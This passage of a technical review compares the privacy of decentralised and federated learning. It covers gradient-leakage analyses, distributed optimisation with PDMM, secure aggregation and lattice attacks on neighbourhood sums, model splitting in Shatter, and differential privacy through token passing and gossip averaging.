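| Ring, secure aggregation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Server, secure aggregation | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

The average leakage in the two set-ups with secure aggregation is much closer to each other's than to that of the other set-ups. But on the ring, only the two neighbours' information leaks, and each leaks about six times as much as it would through the total a server sees.

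Leaking only a small number of bits per coordinate does not guarantee safety. ResNet18, the image-recognition network in the experiments by Ji and colleagues, has about 11 million parameters. At 0.085 bits each, the total would be more than 900,000 bits, compared with about 25,000 for an uncompressed CIFAR-10 photograph. The true total is much lower because the coordinates of a real gradient are far from independent, but the per-coordinate figures are still better for ranking the four set-ups than for deciding whether any of them is safe.

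The average also gives little information about the number of observers. A server reads ten gradients, while on the ring ten people read two each. Suppose the server's operator is curious with probability q, and each participant is independently curious with a small probability p. With open updates, a curious reader sees a person's gradient with probability q in federated learning and about 2p on the ring. The ring is therefore safer only for people who consider each neighbour less than half as likely to be curious as the operator. With ten neighbours, each would have to be less than about a tenth as likely.

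### More than one exchange

The formula counts what a participant receives in a single exchange, but gossip averaging usually takes several. Later messages also contain other participants' gradients, which the attack by El Mrini and colleagues is designed to separate. If the ten participants keep averaging the same gradients with known, equal weights, a participant who stores every message can solve for the other nine gradients after five messages from each neighbour. The leakage with open updates then rises from 22% of what the server sees to 100%, apart from rounding errors.

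Repeated averaging also undermines the figures for secure aggregation. Because the ring is symmetric, a participant who receives only sums can recover only the combined gradients of pairs at equal distances, such as its two neighbours. The participant directly opposite has no counterpart, so its gradient can be recovered in full after five averaging steps, although the single-exchange formula assigns it zero bits of leakage. If participants compute new gradients after every averaging step, these calculations are only approximate, and the attacker has to rely on gradients changing slowly.

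### Tests with simulated and real gradients

Ji and colleagues checked the ordering by drawing 1,000 random values per participant and estimating the mutual information from them, for networks of 10 to 50 participants and three densities. Leakage rose with density when updates were open and fell with density under secure aggregation. (A sentence in their discussion of a later experiment has the trend for secure aggregation backwards.)

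They then ran gradient inversion on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. The attacker was one of ten participants and had four neighbours and five non-neighbours. Without secure aggregation, it reconstructed a neighbour's picture by inverting that neighbour's gradient. For non-neighbours, it had only the average of their gradients. The researchers scored the results by structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no resemblance. The average scores followed the predicted order, highest for a server with open updates and lowest for a server with secure aggregation.

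The experiment confirms that a single gradient is easier to invert than an average of several. It is weaker evidence about decentralised training as a whole, because the researchers decided in advance which average of the non-neighbours' gradients the attacker would have. An attacker who could separate those gradients, as El Mrini and colleagues did in some cases, would do better.

### Training by distributed optimisation

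Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) obtained their result with a different training algorithm in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*. In D-PSGD, participants train and then average their models. Distributed optimisation combines both steps into one problem, minimising the sum of all participants' errors while requiring neighbours to have equal models. Two standard algorithms for this are ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers) and the closely related PDMM (primal-dual method of multipliers).

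Both methods keep two extra lists of numbers for every link, one at each end, each as long as the model. Participant i's list for its link with j is z_ij. These lists accumulate the disagreement between the two participants' models and push the models closer together. One round of PDMM runs as follows.

1. Participant i chooses the model w_i that minimises f_i(w_i) + Σ_j B_ij z_ij · w_i + (ρ d_i / 2) ‖w_i‖². Here f_i is the error on its own data, d_i is its number of neighbours and ρ is a constant. B_ij is +1 at one end of the link and −1 at the other.
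2. For each neighbour j, it computes the list that j should hold next, z_ji = z_ij + 2ρ B_ij w_i.
3. It sends j only the change from j's previous list, and j adds this change to what it already has.

ADMM differs in step 2, where it takes the average of the old list and the new one.

Step 1 has a consequence for privacy. At the minimum, the derivative of the expression is zero, so

∇f_i(w_i) = −Σ_j B_ij z_ij − ρ d_i w_i.

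Anyone who knows participant i's model and all the lists around it can therefore calculate its gradient. To prevent this, participants choose random starting values for the lists and exchange them once over an encrypted channel. After that, they send only changes to the lists, which don't reveal the starting values. Part of the randomness never fades, but it lies in directions that don't affect the models, so training still converges.

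The algorithm does not give the same protection when it runs through a central server. Every link in a star-shaped network ends at the server, so the server knows all the starting values. Yu and colleagues also note that the lasting part of the randomness mathematically requires at least as many links as nodes, and a star has one link too few.

### What the adversary can still work out

The adversary in this study is a group of cooperating passive participants who can also read every unencrypted message on the network. It is stronger than a single curious neighbour. Suppose A and B are the only two honest participants, they have a link to each other, and for one parameter their gradients are 2 and 5. Their secret starting values on the link are 100 and 70. The adversary can work out three kinds of quantities:

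- **Noisy gradients.** For A, it finds 2 + 100 = 102, and for B, where the sign is reversed, 5 − 70 = −65.
- **Gradient differences.** If A's next gradient is 1.7, the noisy value becomes 101.7. The noise is the same in every round, so the adversary learns that the gradient fell by exactly 0.3.
- **The sum over connected honest participants.** The messages reveal the difference between the two starting values, 100 − 70 = 30. Adding the noisy gradients and subtracting 30 gives 102 − 65 − 30 = 7, which is 2 + 5.

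In general, each sum covers a group of honest participants who can reach one another without passing through the adversary. On the ring of ten, one dishonest participant leaves the other nine connected and learns only the sum of their gradients. If both neighbours of an honest participant are dishonest, that participant forms a group of one, and the adversary learns their individual gradient.

The main theorem puts the leakage of participant i's data between two limits:

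I(X_i; server's view) ≥ I(X_i; decentralised view) ≥ I(X_i; models, gradient differences and group sums).

The server's view consists of all the models and individual gradients, and the last expression also includes the dishonest participants' own data and gradients. The decentralised view equals the server's if the starting values are not random, and approaches the lower limit as the variance of those values grows. The remaining gap is what full gradients reveal about someone's data beyond what the differences and sums reveal.

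The inequality holds because the server's view contains everything in the decentralised adversary's view. The proof uses the same models and gradients for both systems, but in practice the two algorithms produce different models. In decentralised training, participants' models also differ from one another, and the adversary learns each of them in every round. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the membership test that Pasquini and colleagues ran on individual neighbours' models.

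### How large the gap was in experiments

Yu and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple model that predicts yes or no from a weighted sum of the inputs, leaks as much without a server as with one. If a participant has only one record, an attacker can recover it by division from the difference between two rounds' gradients just as well as from a full gradient. In a test with 60 participants, the reconstruction errors were about the same with and without a server.

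The advantage was clearer with neural networks. The researchers simulated 50 participants at random positions and linked those close together. Each participant normally had a small two-layer network and two pictures, either MNIST handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker tried to reconstruct these pictures by gradient inversion.

The noisy gradients stopped being useful very quickly. On MNIST, with a variance of only 0.00001 in the starting values, the attacker could hardly recognise a digit from them, and the model's accuracy did not suffer. The attacker did better with the other two kinds of information, but still worse than with the full gradients that a server receives:

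- **Gradient differences.** Reconstructions were worse than a server's with one, two, four or eight pictures per participant. One reason is that a full gradient often reveals a picture's label by its signs. Differences don't, so the attacker had to try all the labels and keep the best fit. The pictures also became harder to recover in later rounds, when gradients changed less.
- **Group sums.** Reconstructions got worse as the honest group grew from two to four to eight participants, even though the attacker was given the labels.

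Combining the differences with the sums did not help the attacker. Decentralised learning also leaked less than learning with a server with larger networks, two more collections of photographs, two other inversion methods and a membership test based on gradients. This advantage shrank as dishonest participants replaced more of the honest ones. It disappeared when only one honest participant remained, which agrees with the theorem because the group sum is then that participant's gradient.

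These results are fairly convincing for an attacker who works on one round at a time. An attacker who stored the whole run might do better if the model eventually fits a participant's data almost perfectly, because the participant's gradient is then close to zero and the last noisy value is almost all noise. In the example above, that value would be about 100, and subtracting it from the 102 seen in the first round would reveal the gradient of 2. This is consistent with the theorem, whose lower limit includes the differences from all rounds. The problem would matter most for large networks that memorise their training data, and least where participants' data differ so much that no shared model fits everyone.

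The result also covers a rather small part of decentralised learning. In their survey *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted existing methods by whether participants average separately trained models or solve a joint optimisation problem. They found that most decentralised methods, including D-PSGD and BrainTorrent, average separately trained models, and called for more work on joint optimisation.

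### Why the researchers disagree

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what each comparison allows the adversary to see.

| Comparison | What the adversary sees with a server | What it sees without one | Set-up with less leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, participant against participant | The averaged model | Each neighbour's model | Federated |
| Pasquini and colleagues, server against participant | Every gradient | The gradients of neighbours whose own neighbours it also has links to | Equal if the participant has links to everyone |
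| Ji and colleagues, open updates | Every gradient | Its neighbours' gradients | Decentralised |
| Ji and colleagues, secure aggregation | The total over everyone | A weighted sum over its neighbours | Federated |
| Yu and colleagues (2024) | Every gradient | Every model, gradient differences and group sums | Decentralised, or equal in special cases |

Federated learning looks more private in comparisons where the adversary is a curious participant, while decentralised learning looks more private when compared with a federated system whose curious operator reads unprotected updates. Ji and colleagues criticise Pasquini and colleagues for assuming an honest server, since avoiding a trusted server is a main reason for decentralising. The objection is fair for the membership experiments, but Pasquini and colleagues also compared their attacker with a curious server and found that the attacker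 needed many links to match the server.

Both favourable results depend on comparison with a federated server that receives gradients without secure aggregation. If the server uses secure aggregation, the ordering that Ji and colleagues report reverses, and the result on distributed optimisation should reverse too. The server then learns only the sum of the honest participants' gradients, whereas the adversary that Yu and colleagues describe learns at least that much, plus the changes in each person's gradient. Their method therefore leaks less than a server that reads individual updates, but more than one that sees only totals. It is attractive to groups that cannot set up secure aggregation on a server, and less so to those that can.

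The three groups of researchers analysed algorithms that send different messages. Under D-PSGD, an attacker receives a neighbour's model and usually needs further links to find the gradient. On a ring of ten, it has enough links only in the first round or when the models agree. In the protocol that Ji and colleagues studied, the attacker receives the neighbour's gradient directly. With distributed optimisation, it receives only changes in the lists. Yu and colleagues give the different algorithm as one reason for their different result and consider a direct comparison difficult.

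Ji and colleagues average over all positions in the graph, while Pasquini and colleagues let attackers choose their neighbours. If one participant on the ring of ten adds links to the seven others it isn't connected to, the graph's density rises only from 22% to 38%, but that participant can now read every gradient, as a server would. The average is a sensible measure for a group with a fixed graph, where any member might be curious, but it is misleading for an open network, where the curious members are the ones with a reason to add links.

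Both of the favourable studies assume that everyone follows the protocol, whereas Pasquini and colleagues also studied participants who send false updates. The assumption excludes dishonest servers as well as dishonest participants, so it is unclear whether a wider analysis would favour learning with or without a server. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2025), a follow-up to the work on distributed optimisation, found that PDMM limited the damage malicious clients could do to the model, which is a different question from what those clients could learn.

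Ji and colleagues argue that the simple membership test in the earlier work is unreliable. They ran two membership tests on both systems, and the tests gave inconsistent results. This weakens any ranking of the systems based on a single membership test, but it doesn't affect the gradients that Pasquini and colleagues recovered by subtraction.

Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. Touat and colleagues showed that membership leakage depends heavily on how quickly the graph mixes, so results from one fixed topology don't carry over to others. The 2025 survey concluded that the choice between centralised and decentralised learning may depend on the system, the network and the expected adversary. Qiongxiu Li co-authored both favourable studies and the survey, so the case for decentralised learning would benefit from tests by other groups. In 2026, Yu and colleagues, including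 Li and Ji, recovered individual updates from neighbourhood sums, which weakened a protection they had assumed in their earlier comparisons.

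## Hiding individual updates: secure aggregation and model splitting

Most of the attacks on direct neighbours in the previous sections start from an individual update that the attacker can read. Participants can prevent this by masking their updates, so that a receiver learns only a total, or by splitting their models, so that a receiver gets only a piece.

### Masking inside a neighbourhood

In federated learning, secure aggregation has one receiver, the server. On a graph, each participant acts as the server for its own neighbourhood, with its neighbours as clients, and learns the weighted sum it needs for the averaging step but not the individual terms. Yu and colleagues, whose 2026 lattice attack targets this arrangement, note that a network can therefore reuse federated learning protocols by running one copy per neighbourhood.

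The usual protocol uses the pairwise masks described earlier, which cancel out in the total. *DisAgg* (2026), which proposes a more efficient form of secure aggregation, explains that each pair of clients generates its mask from a shared secret key.

Suppose participant A has three neighbours, whose weighted updates for one parameter are 3, 4 and 2. Arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 103 becomes 3 and −3 becomes 97. The first and second neighbours share the mask 60, the first and third share 25, and the second and third share 80.

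| Neighbour | Update | Masks | Message to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | + 60 + 25 | 88 |
| 2 | 4 | − 60 + 80 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | − 25 − 80 | 97 |

The messages add up to 209, which wraps around to 9, the sum of the three updates.

If neighbour 3 goes offline before sending its message, A gets 88 + 24 = 112, or 12 modulo 100, instead of 7, because two masks no longer cancel. The others must then help A remove these masks, using shares of the missing neighbour's secrets that they received in advance. This repair takes a lot of resources in a large federated system. In a later version of the protocol, each client shares keys with only some of the others, which reduces the server's total communication from roughly N² to N log N for N clients.

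Neighbourhoods on a sparse graph are small, so the repair takes little work. But two neighbours of A need a shared key even if they have no link to each other. A participant with four neighbours belongs to four neighbourhoods and has to mask its update differently for each.

### Subtracting one total from another

The masks hide the messages, but the totals can reveal the same information. Suppose participant B has all of A's neighbours except neighbour 3, so its total is 3 + 4 = 7. If A and B cooperate, they can subtract B's total from A's to get neighbour 3's update, 9 − 7 = 2.

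Pasquini and colleagues point out that a single attacker can do this by compromising a second participant or pretending to be one. The attack uses only the correct output of the protocol, so it still works if the participants can verify the sums or compute them inside secure hardware. A rule against sums over very few participants doesn't help either, because the attackers can connect to enough participants for both sums to pass.

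On a complete graph, every participant should receive the same total. But if the protocol tolerates dropouts, B can pretend that neighbour 3 has gone offline and obtain a total that excludes neighbour 3's update. B has to lie to do this, whereas on a sparse graph the two attackers can follow the protocol throughout.

In the published version of their study (2023), Pasquini and colleagues concluded that decentralised learning can match the privacy of federated learning against passive participants only if it combines secure aggregation with a complete graph. Each participant must then communicate as much as a federated server does and also carry out the cryptography. With 36 participants, a round takes 1,260 model transfers (36 × 35), compared with 72 through a server. They saw no gain in privacy to justify the extra communication and computation.

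The extra communication is a strong argument against using secure aggregation in large decentralised networks. It is a weaker argument for ten hospitals with good connections, which would need 90 transfers instead of 20 and may well accept that if they cannot agree on who should run a server.

### Avoiding short loops

A group that wants to keep its graph sparse can make totals harder to combine by choosing a graph without short loops. Subtraction requires two attackers with at least two neighbours in common, and the attackers and any two of those neighbours form a loop of four links. The earlier example, in which three attackers learned p + q, q + r and p + r, requires a loop of six.

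*Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* proves the general rule. If the shortest loop in the graph has 2k links, fewer than k cooperating attackers can never calculate anyone's exact value from the totals. If the graph has no loops, no number of attackers can. A single attacker with at least two fixed neighbours can't either, however many rounds it watches.

The proof assumes that every attacker has either no honest neighbours or at least two, which excludes some easy attacks. On a ring of ten, two adjacent attackers have one honest neighbour each and can read that neighbour's update by subtracting their own contributions from the total, even though the rule seems to require five attackers. A graph without loops always has participants with only one neighbour, who can do the same alone.

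With longer loops, averaging also took more rounds to reach agreement in every graph the researchers stretched, though dense graphs slowed less than sparse ones. The defence is therefore most useful where each participant has several neighbours and colluders are few and unlikely to be adjacent.

### Recovering updates when the weights are hidden

Subtraction is easy with plain sums or known weights. The lattice attack by Yu and colleagues often works even when the protocol hides the weights.

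The attackers first simplify the graph by removing honest participants who have no link to any attacker, since a single round reveals nothing about them. They also remove anyone who is the only honest neighbour of some attacker, since the attackers already have that person's model. The remaining participants form one or more separate groups, called cores, in which every attacker has at least two honest neighbours.

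In a small example of the next stage, three attackers are each linked to the same two honest participants, whose models are p and q. The weights are multiples of 1/5. After subtracting their own contributions and multiplying by 5, the attackers have the numbers below, but they don't know the formulas in the first row.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden formula | p + 2q | 2p + q | p + q |
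| First parameter (p = 10, q = 5) | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Second parameter (p = 3, q = 9) | 21 | 15 | 12 |

In both rows, the first two numbers add up to three times the third: 20 + 25 = 3 × 15 and 21 + 15 = 3 × 12. The same is true for all the model's parameters, so the pattern must come from the weights. Lattice reduction efficiently finds such patterns, which are short lists of whole-number multipliers (here 1, 1 and −3) that make each row add up to zero.

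The weights must also fit the pattern. The three attackers give p the weights (1, 2, 1) and q the weights (2, 1, 1), and in both cases the first two numbers add up to three times the third. A second round of lattice reduction lists small candidates that fit, including the two correct ones as well as (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1).

The attackers then eliminate wrong candidates. Each row of the mixing matrix adds up to 1, so they know the honest participants' weights total 3/5, 3/5 and 2/5. Besides the correct pair of candidates, only (3, 0, 1) with (0, 3, 1) has these totals. If the attackers know that they each have two honest neighbours, they can reject this pair because it contains zeros. They then solve p + 2q = 20 and 2p + q = 25 to get p = 10 and q = 5.

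The wrong pair would have given 20/3 and 25/3, which are blends of the two real models. This may be why Yu and colleagues could sometimes reconstruct recognisable data from wrong solutions.

When all the weights are equal, the unknown coefficients are only 0 or 1, which makes this the hidden subset sum problem. Unequal weights give a harder version with a wider range of coefficients. Yu and colleagues tested both versions on 100 random cores per setting, with participants having four neighbours on average. The table shows how often the candidate list contained all the correct weights.

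| Participants in the core | Attackers among them | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 7 | 96% | 92% |
| 10 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 14 | 98% | 72% |
| 20 | 16 | 100% | 97% |
| 40 | 24 | 44% | – |
| 40 | 32 | 97% | – |

These figures overstate the attackers' success somewhat, because the attackers still have to pick the correct weights from the list. With six attackers out of ten and unequal weights, the list contained about 1,500 candidates on average. Yu and colleagues give details for ten of these cores. The attack failed on one of them. On the other nine, the number of possible solutions left was 1 to 100 for attackers who knew who their neighbours were, 4 to 750 for those who knew only how many neighbours they had, and 22,392 to 11.6 million for those who knew neither. With seven attackers who knew who their neighbours were, only one solution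 was left on seven cores out of ten.

Knowing the neighbours' identities is a realistic assumption, since participants normally exchange addresses or public keys to set up the masks. On a personal computer, the lattice stages took less than 0.3 seconds for each core of participants. The time grows exponentially with the number of honest participants in a core, but random networks of 100 or 200 participants mostly broke up into cores of ten or fewer.

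Yu and colleagues then used the recovered updates to reconstruct photographs, shopping records and tweets, usually with one record per participant. They recovered one tweet, "Where are all the banana slugs?", word for word. With up to eight photographs per participant, reconstructions from the recovered updates were about as good as those from the original updates. A version of the attack that tolerates rounding errors worked on all three kinds of data when the numbers were rounded to eight decimal places, but not when they were rounded to four.

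The attack's main limitation is that each core must contain at least as many attackers as honest participants. In the random graphs, the share of honest participants the attack could not reach fell steeply as the proportion of attackers rose from 40% to 60%. Needing so many attackers makes the attack implausible in a consortium of ten hospitals, but less so in an open network where one operator can run many accounts. Even in a large network, a few attackers may be enough to expose the few people around them.

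The attackers also don't necessarily learn who sent which update. Yu and colleagues say that they are identifying a risk and do not suggest that every decentralised system meets these conditions. Some set-ups resist the attack:

- **A complete graph with equal weights.** As noted earlier, all the attackers receive the same total.
- **A total over the whole network.** Some peer-to-peer protocols have everyone send to everyone and compute one global sum. The attack does not apply to them, but they give up the savings of a sparse graph.
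- **Hidden neighbourhoods.** If attackers know neither the identities nor the number of their neighbours, they usually have too many solutions to choose from. Yu and colleagues regard this as an idealised case.
- **Noise in the total.** When they added random noise to each sum, the original attack found none of the correct weights and the error-tolerant version found 25–50%, which was not enough to finish. However, somebody other than the receiver has to add this noise, and there is no server to do it.

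The lattice stages still work if participants add noise to their own updates before aggregation. The attackers recover the noisy updates, so only the noise protects the data.

### Protocols written for graphs

Several researchers have recently designed secure aggregation protocols for graphs from the start. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation over Regular Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how little secret randomness such a protocol needs if each participant is to broadcast one masked message that works for all its neighbours, instead of sending each a separate message.

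Their main example has six participants with three neighbours each, and arithmetic that wraps around at 5. A trusted party draws three random numbers, N1, N2 and N3. Participants 1, 2 and 3 each receive one of these as their key, and participants 4, 5 and 6 receive combinations of them. Participant 4's key, for instance, is −(2·N1 + N2 + N3). The combinations are chosen so that twice any participant's key plus its neighbours' keys equals zero.

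Suppose N1, N2 and N3 are 1, 3 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 5. Participant 4's key is then −7, or 3. Participant 1's neighbours are participants 2, 3 and 4, with updates 1, 0 and 3. Each broadcasts its update plus its key, so the messages are 4, 2 and 1. Participant 1 adds these messages and twice its own key to get 4 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 9, or 4, which is the sum of the three updates.

Zhang and colleagues proved that no protocol can do better on rings, complete graphs and the six-person graph above. Each participant has to hold a key as long as its update and broadcast a message of the same length, so masking adds nothing to the size of the message. All the keys together need as much independent randomness as d updates, where d is the number of neighbours each participant has. A large network therefore needs no more randomness than a small one with the same d.

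The protocol needs a trusted third party to generate and distribute the keys, which brings back a central role that removing the server was meant to eliminate. The proof also covers only a single curious participant. Participants still learn exact sums over their own neighbourhoods, so colluders can compare these sums as before.

Pairs of participants can agree on keys themselves, but this may increase traffic. *Optimal Communication Rate of Secure Aggregation over Ring Networks with Pairwise Keys* (2026) describes a protocol for a ring that uses only keys shared between each participant's two neighbours. Its communication is the minimum possible under these conditions, but the sparse graph and the restriction to pairwise keys can together raise that minimum.

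*Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) also reduces traffic, but by having participants send only the K largest entries of their gradients. Everyone who stays online recovers the sum. Before training, participants have to share secret data about how the entries are shuffled, and the communication this requires grows with the full size of the gradient. The method works equally well with a server, which would decode the sum and send it to everyone. It therefore reduces traffic in decentralised learning without making it more private than learning with a server.

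### Splitting the model among virtual participants

Biswas, Even and colleagues (2024), in *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning*, avoid both cryptographic masks and noise. In their system, Shatter, each participant runs several virtual participants, small programs that pass on messages under their own identities.

1. The participant trains its model and divides the parameters at random into k equal pieces. Everyone uses the same division in every round.
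2. It gives one piece to each of its k virtual participants.
3. The virtual participants join a new random graph, in which each sends its piece to r others and receives r pieces.
4. They pass the received pieces back to their owner, who averages them with its own model, parameter by parameter. Where no copy of a parameter has arrived, it keeps its own.

Sending only part of a model reduces traffic, but it doesn't always protect privacy. Biswas and colleagues ran gradient inversion on updates containing only one parameter in eight. The reconstructed pictures were recognisable when participants sent the parameters that had changed most, but too blurred to interpret when they sent a random selection. But sending one random piece and discarding the rest lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 16.9 percentage points, which is why Shatter sends all the pieces through different identities.

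The main tests used CIFAR-10 photographs divided very unevenly among 100 participants. The baseline also draws a new random graph each round but sends whole models. For membership inference, the table shows the probability that the attack scores a random training record above a random new one, so guessing would score 50%. In the linkability attack, the attacker has everyone's training data and tries to match each update or piece to its owner. Guessing succeeds 1% of the time.

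| | Whole models | 2 virtual participants each | 16 virtual participants each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the models | 51.7% | 53.2% | 55.3% |
| Membership inference (median) | 88% | 83% | 58% |
| Linkability attack | 36.5% | – | 2.5% (median) |

With 16 virtual participants, Shatter also prevented gradient inversion from producing anything recognisable on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose because the pieces mix more thoroughly than whole models do. With eight virtual participants, Shatter reduced membership inference by 3.4 to 4 percentage points on tweets, where whole models already leaked little, and by 0.8 to 15.1 points on film ratings, without making the models worse.

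Shatter sends 2 + 1/r times as much data as D-PSGD, where r is the number of links each virtual participant has. This is between 2 and 2.5 times as much, because pieces travel through the virtual participants on both ends. With k virtual participants, the number of messages grows by a factor of 2k + k/r, or about 35 for 16 virtual participants with six links each, though each message is much smaller. Someone also has to host all the virtual participants.

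The protection depends heavily on attackers being unable to tell which pieces belong together. Splitting hardly changes how much of a person's model a given attacker receives on average. With 100 participants and eight links each, the share is about 8.1% per round with whole models and 7.8% with eight pieces. But instead of either a whole model or nothing, the attacker receives scattered, unlabelled pieces. An attacker who could match the pieces, for example by watching traffic between participants and their virtual participants, would undo much of the protection.

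Biswas and colleagues assume that outsiders cannot make this connection and that the network's members are verified and do not collude. If attackers do pool their pieces, the protection shrinks, and in the worst case it is no better than when participants share whole models. Their implementation uses a central coordinator to draw the random graph each round, although they suggest that participants could do this themselves. They leave attackers who alter the models to future work.

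In secure aggregation, a masked message provably reveals nothing beyond the total, whereas the evidence for Shatter's protection is mainly that three existing attacks failed. Two of these were designed for whole models, and the attacker filled in the missing parameters with the previous round's average. An attack designed for Shatter might do better. Biswas and colleagues also note that the finished model can still leak information, and that participants who want a formal guarantee against this could add noise before splitting their models, though this would reduce accuracy.

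## Adding noise: differential privacy when nobody is trusted

Secure aggregation hides what each participant sends, but the receiver still learns the exact total, and the finished model can reveal training data to anyone who uses it. Random noise can limit both leaks. With enough noise, the messages look almost the same whatever one person's data contain, and this holds against every possible attack. The noise also makes the model less accurate, by an amount that depends on who adds it and who sees the messages.

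### What differential privacy promises

A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. The probability can grow by a factor of at most about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. The small number δ, often one in 100,000, allows for rare exceptions.

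Ignoring δ, an attacker who considers D and D′ equally likely before seeing the output can be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure of either one afterwards. This limit is 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.995% at ε = 10, so the formal guarantee at ε = 10 is very weak.

In training, "one person's data" can mean a single record or a participant's whole dataset, and hiding a whole dataset takes more noise. Privacy loss also accumulates, because training publishes something every round. Two runs of an (ε, δ)-private algorithm on the same data are together (2ε, 2δ)-private at worst.

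### Central and local noise

Suppose 10,000 people each hold a number between 0 and 1 and want to know the average. In the central form of differential privacy, a trusted party collects the numbers, computes the average and adds noise once. One person can change the average by at most 1/10,000, so a little noise is enough. In the local form, nobody trusts anybody, so each person adds noise before sending their number, and the noise has to hide a number that could be anything from 0 to 1.

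The usual method adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε times the largest change one person can cause. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this is 9.7 times the largest change. If 10,000 people each hold a number between 0 and 1, a trusted party's average is off by about 0.001. In the local form, each person's number carries independent noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √10,000 = 100, which leaves an error of about 0.1.

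The local error is therefore 100 times the central error, or √n times for n people. *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* (Cyffers and Bellet, 2020) states that no local method can do better for sums. Some researchers quote the squared error instead, where the gap is a factor of n.

Local noise suits decentralised learning because it needs no coordinator. But the local guarantee assumes an adversary who sees every message, while a participant in a graph sees only the messages it sends and receives.

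### Counting only what a participant sees

Cyffers and Bellet built this limit into the definition. Let O_v(A(D)) be the messages that participant v sends or receives when the group runs algorithm A on data D. The algorithm satisfies network differential privacy if, for every two participants u and v, and every D and D′ that differ only in u's data,

P[O_v(A(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[O_v(A(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

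If everybody saw every message, this would be the same as the local form. Otherwise, u's contribution may pass through other participants before it reaches v, and be mixed with their data and noise. The same amount of noise then gives a stronger guarantee, an effect known as privacy amplification by decentralisation. The amplification requires encrypted links, so that v cannot read other people's messages.

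Their algorithms use a token, a running total that travels from person to person. Suppose four people on a ring hold the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 6. Person 1 adds 3 and a noise value of 40, and passes on 43. Person 2 adds 5 and person 3 adds 2, both without noise, which makes 50. Only every third step adds noise, so person 4 adds 6 and a new noise value of −25, and passes on 31. When the token returns, person 1 can subtract the 43 they sent, which leaves −12, the sum of the other three numbers and a noise value that person 1 doesn't know.

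With n people, someone adds noise once every n − 1 steps, so between two visits of the token to the same person, at least one noise value is added to the others' contributions. If σ is the noise that hides one contribution locally, ten laps among 10,000 people leave a total noise of 3.2σ, which a trusted party could not improve on, compared with 316σ if everyone adds noise at every step. At equal accuracy, this reduces ε to order 1/√n of its local value. Cyffers and Bellet proved a similar gain for counting how many people fall into each of several categories.

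The ring no longer protects a person's value if their two neighbours collude. In the example, person 1 sent 43 and person 3 received 48, so together they know that person 2's value is 5. Everyone could instead add a small share of the noise, about σ/√n each, but a person between two colluders would be protected only by their own share.

The second version uses a complete graph. Whoever holds the token adds a contribution with full local noise, then passes the token to a random person. By the time it returns to v, about n others have typically added to it, and v doesn't know which ones. The gain is again a factor of order √n, and in numerical comparisons it appeared with 20 or more participants. Collusion does less damage here. A group of c colluders reduces the guarantee to that of a network of n/c people, so 100 colluders among 10,000 reduce the gain from about 100-fold to about tenfold.

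For training, the token carries the model. The person holding it takes one noisy gradient step and passes the model on, and every later noisy step further obscures the earlier ones. Compared with the local form, this reduces ε by a factor of order √n/ln n, which is about 11 for n = 10,000 people, ignoring constants. The simple formula gives this reduction only after tens of millions of steps, but a numerical calculation gives stronger guarantees for shorter runs.

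Cyffers and Bellet tested the method on a simple model that makes yes-or-no predictions from housing data, with 2,000 participants each holding eight records. After 20,000 steps, the method nearly matched training with central noise at both ε = 10 and ε = 1, while training with local noise diverged at ε = 1.

These guarantees on the complete graph assume that nobody knows who sent them the token or where it goes next. Cyffers and Bellet can drop this assumption, but then the full gain appears only after about n² steps, and they say people seldom run that many in practice.

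### Noise followed by gossip

Passing a single token is slow because only one participant works at a time. *Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) analyses gossip averaging, in which everyone works at once. Each participant adds Gaussian noise to its value once, then averages with its neighbours several times. In training, participants repeat this after every gradient step.

They measure privacy separately for each pair. The loss from u to v is a number for how much v can learn about u's data, in a variant called Rényi differential privacy that makes losses easier to add up. Each message that v receives from a neighbour w after t averaging steps costs participant u this share of the full local loss:

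(weight of u's value in the message)² / (sum of the squares of all the weights in the message).

The numerator measures how strongly u's data enter the message, and the denominator measures how much of everyone's noise enters it. In the chain of five with symmetric weights, participant 2's fourth message to participant 1 was (9x1 + 8x2 + 6x3 + 3x4 + x5) / 27. The ratio for participant 5 is 1/(81 + 64 + 36 + 9 + 1) = 1/191, or about half a per cent. But participant 2's first message contains only its own noisy value, so participant 2 incurs the full local privacy loss. By this formula, privacy loss falls with distance in the graph, and participants have no more privacy against direct neighbours than local noise provides.

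The privacy loss to v, averaged over all the other participants, is T/n times the local loss, where T is the number of messages v receives. A good graph therefore mixes quickly with few messages. The table shows how many times smaller the squared error is than with local noise, at the same average privacy loss and ignoring constants and logarithms. A factor of n would match the error with a trusted party.

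| Graph of n participants | Everyone averages at every step | One random link at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Expander (few links each, fast mixing) | n | n |
| Torus with four neighbours each | √n | No gain |
| Complete graph | No gain | n |
| Ring | No gain | No gain |

The first column shows no gain for the complete graph because every participant hears from all the others at each step. With 10,000 participants, a gain of √n in squared error is a factor of 100, which makes the error itself ten times smaller.

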